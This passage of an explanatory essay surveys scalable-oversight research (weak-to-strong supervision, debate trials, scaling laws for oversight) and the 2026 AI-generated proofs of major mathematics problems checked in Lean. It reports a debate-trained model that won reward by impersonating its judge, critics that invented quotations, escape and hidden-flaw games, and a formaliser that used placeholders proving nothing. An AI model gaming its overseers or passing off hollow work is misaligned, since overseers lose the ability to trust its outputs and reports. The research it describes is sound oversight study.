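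A plausible explanation is that the strong model already knew how to do the tasks, and the labels only had to show it what the researchers wanted. Mistakes in the labels do less harm when they are random. If a supervisor gets 20% of labels wrong at random, the strong model has no pattern of mistakes to learn, but if the supervisor approves every wrong answer that sounds confident, the model can learn to sound confident. *EnsemW2S* (2024) improved results by combining several weak supervisors. This should help most when the supervisors make different mistakes, and human experts who learned from the same textbooks may make the same ones.

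### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some problems cross so many fields that no single expert can recognise the right answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use each expert's ability to rule out wrong answers. For example, a cardiologist who can't identify a patient's illness may be sure that it isn't heart disease.

In one method, an AI system answers multiple-choice questions in which each option falls within one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the option in her field is correct. If she says yes, they have the answer. If she says no, they have ruled out that option, and they record whether the AI had chosen it.

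Suppose there are four options, and the AI has chosen the ruled-out option in 10% of such cases. A wrong answer is one of three wrong options, so a randomly chosen specialist catches it only a third of the time. The AI must therefore be wrong about 30% of the time and right about 70%. In general, if *K* is the number of options and *q* is the share of cases in which the AI avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

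(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2),

which here is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

The researchers need many such judgements, because each contains little information. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, about 386 judgements give as precise an estimate as 100 full answers. With 20 options, the number rises to about 2,670. Any error in *q* is also multiplied by three with four options and by 19 with 20, so the specialists have to be very reliable when they say no.

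Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks, including medical and financial ones, and used the estimates to improve an AI agent. With this method, the minister can estimate how often a system is right, but not whether it is right about the treatment she is considering. The method also depends on the correct answer being on the list and within some specialist's field. A drug that works through an unknown mechanism would fall outside every specialist's field.

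### Tests of debate

Debate has the longest experimental record of these methods. The experimenters knew the right answers in all the tests below except one of the four games, a role-play in which another model decided the winner.

| Test | Who judged | What the judge lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Images of digits, 2018 | A simple image classifier | All but four or six pixels |
| Questions about a story, 2024 | People and weaker AI models | The text of the story |
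| Mathematics, code and logic, 2024 | Weaker AI models | Skill |
| Four games, 2025 | Weaker AI models | Skill |
| Programming and grid puzzles, 2026 | Weaker AI models | Skill |
| Training on mathematics, 2026 | A weaker AI model | Skill |
| Claims about science and technology, 2026 | People and AI models | Specialist knowledge |

In a 2018 test, Irving and colleagues had two systems compete to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. This debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

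In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues obtained similarly large gains when debaters could read and quote from a story that the judges couldn't see. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker models from 48% to 76%. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that most findings about debate come from tests that create an artificial barrier by withholding material from the judge. The minister can read all the trial reports she wants, but she has difficulty understanding them. In 2024, Kenton and other colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested weaker models as judges without hiding anything from them, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

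*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI it supervises changes. AI models played four games in which one side tried to defeat the other's supervision. In one, a model argued for an answer to a weaker judge. In the others, models hid flaws in code, concealed their role in the party game Mafia, or tried to escape from a fictional company.

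Engels and colleagues rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. A player wins half its games against an equal, about 9% against an opponent rated 400 points higher, and about 1% against one rated 800 points higher. A model therefore has little chance of supervising a much stronger one in a single step. The researchers also calculated what would happen if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which then supervised the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps with an 85% chance each would all succeed only about 52% of the time.

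For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for the escape game. The rates were lower for stronger systems. Debate did best because more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges were better at finding the truth. With code, more capable models produced working hidden flaws more often, but more capable inspectors were only slightly better at finding them. The calculation extends trends from a few models and simple games, so the ranking is more credible than the exact percentages.

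*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer, then added a critic that could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 7 to 16 points higher than with consultancy. The judge improved mostly by approving fewer wrong answers, which matters most on hard problems, where an AI gets few answers right.

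The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the minister could test both conditions before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so a single critique might be enough.

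In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model acted as judge and provided the rewards, and the correct answers were used only to measure the results. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval by means other than answering correctly. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Over the course of training, the judge's comments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its accuracy fell.

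With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. By the measure that Burns and colleagues used, debate recovered 45% of the gap between the latter two. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy held after the peak with a critic and fell without one. This stability is more useful than the higher peak, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked if nobody knows the right answers.

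Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply offset much of the damage. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they were not training their models to win. In another test, a critic that learned from the correct answers became good at recognising wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

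The most direct evidence about people comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 non-experts. Each participant chose between two claims about a little-known development in science or technology, read arguments written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken belief about the subject.

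The share of people who chose the right claim rose from 41.3% (38 of 92) before a debate to 57.6% (53 of 92) after it. With a consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Debate clearly corrected some mistakes, but guessing would have produced 50%, and the sample is too small to rule out that people did no better than that after the debate.

When Carro and colleagues counted the judges' votes in groups and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not help. The minister might therefore do better to ask several advisers to judge a debate separately than to have them discuss it together.

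AI judges gained less from debate. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that companies should be wary of replacing human judges with weaker models. A weak judge did succeed in the training experiment, but a step in mathematics is easier to check than a claim about an unfamiliar technology.

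### Questions with known answers

A sceptic can object that researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on questions somebody can already answer. People need them for questions nobody can answer, where experimenters could not tell whether the judge was right.

Researchers reply that the gap between a judge and an expert can stand in for the gap between humans and more capable machines. In a design called sandwiching, laypeople use an AI to answer questions that it can answer more accurately than they can alone, and experts who are more accurate than both check the answers. If laypeople can match the experts with the AI's help, experts with similar help might be able to supervise a system that outperforms them. Bowman and colleagues used this design in their experiment.

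If a method can't help a layperson judge what a chemist knows, it is unlikely to help the chemist judge what no human knows, so failures are worth taking seriously. Successes are harder to extend to more advanced AI, because laypeople and experts share most of their concepts, and experts can put their knowledge into words that other people have learned to understand. A system far beyond human ability might rely on ideas that have no such explanation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their test, where the judge and the model it supervised were built and trained in similar ways. They add that the comparison would be fairer if companies used each generation of AI to judge the next.

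Most of the tests also use short questions with a single right answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project, which even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. Researchers could get closer to the real problem by holding debates on open questions that later events will settle, such as the result of an ongoing clinical trial. The judges would have no expert to rely on, and the experimenters would eventually learn the answer.

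Carlsmith has asked whether methods like these could let untrained workers assess new work in string theory, a branch of physics that treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. Untrained workers probably could not do this, even with such methods. Debate might let them settle a dispute over a step of algebra, but most disputes would involve concepts that physicists take years to learn, and explaining each one would require explaining several others first. The workers' labels would not help a stronger model either, because labels no better than guesses contain no information about which theories are good. Specialists could rule out a theory that contradicts itself, but many consistent theories would remain, and physicists have no experiment with which to choose between them.

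The minister is better placed than those workers because she can ask pharmacologists to judge a debate about her treatment. They already know the concepts, and the system may be only somewhat ahead of them. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that oversight works best across gaps of that size.

### Use by AI companies

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there was no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Laboratories publish little about how they train their best models, so some may use these protocols without saying so. In 2024 OpenAI said it was starting to provide the people who rate its models' answers with a model that criticises code. This is close to the methods in the experiments, but OpenAI was announcing work under way rather than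 reporting results.

Companies do use AI to check AI in looser ways. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic relies partly on automatic reviews of the code its agents write. They also quote an OpenAI researcher who says that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced. Such reviews resemble a debate with a single critique, but there may be nobody checking what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped only when the judge checked what they said.

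The extra training that debate requires may be one reason companies have been slow to go further. In the training experiment, only half of the debate examples taught the model to solve problems, while the rest taught it to criticise. Kenton and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. A company that can score answers automatically has little reason to take on this extra training. The case for debate is strongest for work that no program can score, but it has not yet been shown to succeed on such work.

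## Machine proofs in mathematics in 2026

A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so mathematicians depend less than the health minister does on debates between AI systems. In 2026 AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Most experts accepted that the best-checked answers were correct, but they disagreed sharply about how much those answers had contributed to mathematics.

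Mathematicians had met a milder version of this difficulty before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and had a computer check each one. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that no referee could redo this check by hand, and that doubt remained until a formal proof in 2005. But Appel and Haken had devised the argument and could explain it, and had delegated only the calculation to the computer.

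### From May to September

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 by 10 grid with unit spacing, for example, has 180 such pairs. He conjectured that even in the best arrangements the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how the model built arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows, using tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for unrelated purposes.

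eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI found the result while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. The company had reason to be careful because one of its vice-presidents had claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had only found existing solutions.

This time nine mathematicians published a companion paper on the same day. They verified the argument, rewrote it in the language of their field, and explained that experts had needed to discuss, simplify and improve it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He wrote that he would have recommended the result without hesitation if a person had submitted it to the field's leading journal. In August OpenAI published ten more results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*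 says the May proof had already inspired further work.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a 166-page proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can break down in a finite time, together with a version in Lean. Engineers use these equations to describe how fluids flow, but nobody had shown whether their solutions always stay smooth. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

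NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and then set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. About 10,000 AI agents spent 88 hours on Navier-Stokes. NPR estimates that this cost $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's public prices. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

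Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been close to their own solution, using several AI tools, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster says OpenAI offered to name him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge. He also believes that the company, or perhaps its agents, knew more about their approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs, and neither side has published evidence that settles the matter.

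Few mathematicians doubted the proof, because the Lean code compiled, but those who tried to read the paper learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, said it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it. On 11 September he and 24 other medallists published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

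### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. People called the release a drop, a dump and a carpet bombing, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled his 7 October blog post "The Mathocalypse". Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) collected the main figures in *On mass-produced math*.

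| Measure | Figure on 10 October |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with published results | 372 |
| Claimed as fully solved | 63%, or about 234 |
| Claimed as solved in special cases | 27%, or about 100 |
| With a complete Lean certificate | 42%, or about 156 |
| Manuscripts withdrawn | 3 |
| Manuscripts repaired | 14 |

The 372 problems are about 9% of those OpenAI tried, but this is only a rough success rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so it may have left out minor successes. Also, more than a third of the published results are only partial.

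Counts of the Lean certificates also vary. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives 162 machine-checked papers, whereas Information Age (2026) reports OpenAI's claim to have formalised 300 of the main results. Some of these figures may be for papers and others for problems or results, and OpenAI had said it would keep adding certificates.

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI says it found the problems in its own audit. A company representative also said that about half the results had been published without full verification, so the 17 faulty manuscripts are better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the error rate.

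Some manuscripts also depend on others. One contains the model's claimed proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions, which would settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If, for illustration, each of the three arguments had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

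The most thoroughly checked major result concerned the Riemann zeta function, a formula that helps describe how the prime numbers are distributed. The function's zeros are the inputs at which it equals zero, and the important ones lie in a vertical strip between horizontal coordinates 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, these all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. The October proof shows that none lie to the right of 7/8 or, by symmetry, to the left of 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip.

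Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error in the usual estimate of the number of primes below *x* to *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would limit it to *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10²⁴, these limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹².

OpenAI says that most of the results came from one fixed procedure and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It made exceptions for the zeta result and at least one other. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt concerns how the model reached its answers, which does not affect the soundness of a proof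 that passes every check.

### Yang-Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture grew out of a question about how little area a needle needs to turn around, and mathematicians had previously proved it in up to three dimensions.

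Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that for puzzles such as whether any setting of *n* switches satisfies a list of simple rules, the time needed to solve the hardest ones grows exponentially with *n*. If the hypothesis is false, faster methods exist than most computer scientists expected, though this doesn't mean that every problem in NP can be solved quickly. OpenAI released the model's output for both results so that experts could examine it.

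By the end of October, OpenAI had not released its 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, so outsiders could not check it. The theory underlies much of particle physics, and the Millennium problem asks mathematicians to show that it makes mathematical sense and that its particles have a minimum mass above zero. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI claims to have proved that the theory exists. A committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with the proof, and said it would like to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

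On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which superseded the October result on the zeta function after six weeks. He had worked on the proof with Anthropic's Claude for about six weeks. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no readable proof. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

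The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute will consider awarding the prize only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it, and a Lean certificate alone meets none of these requirements.

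### What a Lean certificate guarantees

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's century-old definition of a proof as a list of statements. Each statement must either be an axiom or be a statement *B* that follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Lean uses a richer logic, but its kernel, the small program that checks proofs, applies the same principle.

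If the kernel works correctly, a certificate guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions in the code and any assumptions written into the theorem. It does not guarantee that the statement is the one people intended, or that a paper published with the code contains the same argument.

A formal statement can differ from the intended one because a familiar word or symbol has an unfamiliar definition. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers. Lean will therefore accept a proof that the difference between two natural numbers is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction.

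DeMillo and Lipton give a historical example in which the definition was at fault. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler stated that in a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had assumed that solids have no holes or cavities, and mathematicians needed a hundred years to say exactly which solids the formula covers. A program that checked his formula against a poor definition could have certified the wrong theorem.

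Every check of a definition relies on other definitions. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that this regress can end only when a person judges, unaided, that a formal object means what people informally intend. That judgement is much easier for some theorems than for others. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement of the October zeta result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. Mathlib already contained the exact statement Alpöge proved, so neither he nor Claude could have chosen an easier version. A claim that a treatment is safe would need many more definitions, most of them open to dispute.

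Hollow definitions can also make a proof look complete. If somebody defines "safe drug" by a condition that every drug meets, Lean will accept a proof that any drug is safe. Lean's tools flag proofs that use its official marker for an unfinished step, but they don't flag hollow definitions.

A research team had an automated system formalise the unit distance result. Park reports that the proof needed algebraic number theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. The system filled the gap with placeholders that satisfied Lean's rules but proved nothing. A reader who checked only for compiler errors could have mistaken the output for a proof.

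Another team completed a formalisation by assuming the two deepest results the proof needed. Lean therefore certified that Erdős's conjecture is false if those two results hold. Mathematicians proved both long ago, so the assumptions matter little to readers who trust those results. But a theorem of the same form could assume something unproved, and a check of Lean's axioms would not reveal it, because the assumption is part of the theorem's statement. In *Erdos90*, plby has since posted a further formal proof of the result that came from an AI model. Anyone relying on it should check what its theorem assumes.

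A sound certificate can also fail to support the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The proof factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT substituted the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned code that compiled. The code proved the theorem even though the submitted proof was wrong.

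They found mismatches of this sort in OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a certain function and its derivatives. According to the paper, the limit holds if one controls four more derivatives of the starting function than of the result, but the Lean code requires five. In another passage, the paper limits an effect of pressure using one measure of the fluid's velocity. The Lean proof uses a different argument, and its limit also depends on how sharply the velocity varies.

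Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does prove the theorem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, as Hindustan Times reports. A mathematician can therefore rely on the theorem but should check any intermediate result herself before borrowing it from the paper. Intermediate results are often what other mathematicians most want from a proof.

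They also prove that no procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical language, a task they rank as harder than deciding whether any given program will stop. People can still compare one paper with one piece of code, and AI can help. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes, although confirming the details by hand was slow.

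The kernel may contain mistakes too. DeMillo and Lipton describe a series of faults that people and AI agents found in Lean during the summer of 2026. Lean even accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Nanoda, an independently written checker, made the same mistake. DeMillo and Lipton fear that a fault like this could enter a shared library, because one contradiction would let Lean prove any statement.

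They also argue that a reader has to trust the AI model that produced the argument, which goes too far, since a sound kernel rejects an invalid step whoever wrote it. Having to trust the kernel is a real problem, and the people who checked the Riemann proof took steps to reduce that problem. The checkers used several versions of the kernel, including two programs with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid argument. Hindustan Times explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. The checkers also worked from an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. According to unwire.hk, Sutherland confirmed that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

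All this makes an error in the Riemann proof very unlikely, but it took many experts a day of coordinated work on the most famous problem in mathematics. Not all of October's lesser results will get the same attention.

### The dispute among mathematicians

Better checks would weaken DeMillo and Lipton's objections to definitions and software, but their main objection would remain even if every check were perfect. In a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, they argued that a theorem becomes reliable because people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it. Someone who reads a proof can also adapt its methods to other problems. DeMillo and Lipton now write that a proof nobody can read gives people a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and is practically useless.

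DeMillo and Lipton are right about what readers lose, but knowing only that a theorem is true is still useful. Mathematicians have published many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Alpöge's proof removes that condition from all of them, whether or not anybody understands it. DeMillo and Lipton reply that such theorems were valid all along, because nobody systematically deletes the "if". But those theorems established only that their conclusions follow from the hypothesis, and with the proof, mathematicians now know that the conclusions are true.

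The practical gains are small so far. One consequence is that programs can now run a standard test for prime numbers without relying on chance, but Leech and colleagues point out that the version that relies on chance is already fast. Hector Pasten, a Chilean number theorist, expected more from a proof that mathematicians could understand. He thought it would connect branches of mathematics that are now only partly linked.

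DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal checkers would always report failure for truly interesting theorems, because people never finish refining the definitions. Their own description of the October release is hard to reconcile with this prediction, and the Riemann proof contradicts it. They suggest that AI companies submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain it and answer questions from the audience. That would be a reasonable test of whether anybody understands the result, but a weaker test than Lean of whether it is true, because an audience can miss a gap in a long argument.

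Unreadable answers may also do harm. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, says that publishing them "contaminates" mathematics by discouraging people from looking for more illuminating routes to the same result. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age that a senior colleague had tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems and told her he would have thrown it straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics described the release as "a demonstration of power" and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

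OpenAI says it wants to give scientists tools that speed up discovery, and has offered 100,000 of them free access to its best models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. It describes the October release as a way to help further progress, and has promised workshops, conferences and clearer papers. It also has a commercial motive, since Lee suggests success in mathematics could make investors think OpenAI is close to human-level AI before a planned stock market listing.

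OpenAI can fairly answer that its critics have asked for different things. In September some complained that it had announced more than 100 solutions without publishing proofs. In October others complained that it had published hundreds of manuscripts before anyone had reviewed them, and by the end of that month mathematicians objected that it was holding back the Yang-Mills proof. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up in September urged AI companies to publish promptly, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. But the group also asked them to disclose their prompts and to avoid turning results into marketing. OpenAI only partly met the request about prompts, and it published papers that experts could not read, which nobody had asked for.

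### Who directed the work

Mathematicians posed nearly all the famous problems, but AI companies decided which ones their systems would attempt. OpenAI came to the unit distance problem through a test, to Navier-Stokes through a rumour about its rivals, and to the October problems through an internal evaluation. It also decided which October results were significant. Its advisory group has no say over how fast it pursues new results. If OpenAI had wanted something different, the results would have been different, so in a meaningful sense the company was directing the work and the wider community of mathematicians was not.

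The usual way to produce a formal proof helps to explain why the papers were so hard to read. Bastounis and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the AI revises its code until Lean accepts the code. Nothing in that loop rewards the AI for explaining the proof clearly, or even for making it match the accompanying paper. If mathematicians wanted an argument they could learn from, someone had to ask for one and be able to tell whether the AI had produced it. No program can score clarity as reliably as Lean checks validity, so clarity is neglected in the same way that teachers neglect what tests don't measure.

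Alpöge directed his own project more closely. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he steered the research towards a promising approach, but he wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. He had still chosen the problem, and Lean would have shown him if the proof had failed, which is enough to direct an AI towards a theorem without knowing how to direct each step.

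His decision to publish at that stage divided his colleagues. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof without understanding it fully, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said the proof didn't answer the question why. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports these reactions and Tao's remark that there is at least a human author to consult.

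### From an answer to knowledge

The May result came with an explanation, so other mathematicians could start building on it at once, although nobody yet had a complete formal proof. The Navier-Stokes result in September came with a formal proof but no explanation, and at the end of October mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof, even though they had better evidence that it was correct than they'd had for the May result.

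In May, the nine mathematicians had to see the proof before the announcement, so OpenAI must have been willing to wait for them. In September, it was racing two people who were close to a solution. Buckmaster says the September announcement forced him to rush out his preliminary results, which drew heavily on AI. He doesn't consider them well written, but he thinks the introduction contains all the key ideas. Maynard regretted that an episode that could have shown how well people and AI can work together had become a "scrappy, messy battle" because of human decisions.

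The comparison isn't controlled, because the May proof used tools that number theorists already knew, and the Navier-Stokes proof may have been harder to explain no matter how long OpenAI waited. The method used in May also takes a lot of expert time. At nine mathematicians per problem, the October release would have needed 3,348 mathematicians, or fewer working for much longer.

AI could take over some of this work, and the Riemann proof is early evidence that an explanation can follow a machine-checked proof. According to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, people soon cut its 17 million lines of code to about 300,000, and to 76,000 with more extreme compression. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an account of the methods, and some Fields medallists are beginning to understand the argument. Shortening the code was safe because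 Lean could check each new version. Nobody has a comparable check for explanations, so mathematicians will have to read Rubinstein's account and judge it themselves.

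## Solutions beyond human understanding

Mathematicians are slowly coming to understand the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so they mainly lacked time. People might never understand some other solutions, however long they studied them. Whether such solutions exist matters to the health minister when her experts can't follow a treatment her AI proposes. If they could learn to follow it, she has a reason to pay for teaching and wait; otherwise, she has to direct the AI without understanding what it does.

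### Whether anything is permanently out of reach

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other being could understand. Any ordinary computer can run every program that any other can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch thinks brains are computers in this sense, so a superintelligence could differ from a person only in memory and speed, and people can add to both with machines.

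Deutsch also argues against the idea that people can explain events within some region of the world but that everything outside it is inexplicable. He reasons that events outside would still affect events inside, so the explanations inside would fail too. He concludes that believing in such a boundary is no better than believing in the supernatural.

The weak step in the argument is from computing something to understanding it. A patient clerk could carry out a superintelligence's calculations with pencil and paper, and after a million years he might still have no idea what they were about. Deutsch agrees that running programs isn't enough, but he thinks people can also invent and criticise explanations without limit. His opponents dispute that this ability is unlimited.

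One opponent is the philosopher Colin McGinn, who wrote in 1989 that a mind is "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that theory. Monkeys, for example, can't grasp the theory of electrons. Human minds also evolved, so McGinn expects that there are theories they can't grasp either, and he suggests that one of these is the theory linking the brain to conscious experience. People can't learn about neurons through introspection, or learn what an experience feels like by observing the brain. He doubts that any concept people could form from either source would connect the two.

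The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction in the 1970s between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. A rat can learn many mazes, but it can't learn one that requires a turn at every prime number. Chomsky thinks human limits have the same source as human strengths. Children learn a language from little evidence because they consider only certain kinds of grammar, and a mind with such strong leanings will do badly on tasks that don't suit them.

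Neither McGinn nor Chomsky can prove that a particular question is beyond human understanding, because people who have failed so far may only need more time. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but about 25 years later scientists began to determine it from starlight. The comparison with animals is also incomplete, because rats and monkeys don't write down what they learn and pass it on for others to extend.

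An explanation may also exist but take more than a lifetime to learn. Suppose an expert absorbs one step of an unfamiliar explanation every five minutes and studies for 2,000 hours a year. She would absorb 960,000 steps in a 40-year career, and an explanation with ten million steps would take her more than 400 years. Deutsch could still say that humans could understand it, but the minister would be no better off than if McGinn were right.

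Better teaching would shorten the work, as it has for calculus, which students now learn in a year or two. But some things have no short description. There are 2ⁿ possible computer files of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so no method can shorten more than about one file in 1,000 by that much. Useful solutions are not random files, and most have patterns that people can exploit, but the best solution may not have a short explanation.

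Eleven experts could divide an explanation of ten million steps among themselves and learn it in 40 years. Each could answer for a part, but none would understand the whole. This is still too slow for a minister who has to decide next year, so she is in the same position as if no human could ever understand the solution. Teaching and dividing the work can help with a long explanation, but not with a solution that is permanently beyond human understanding.

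### Teaching people what machines have found

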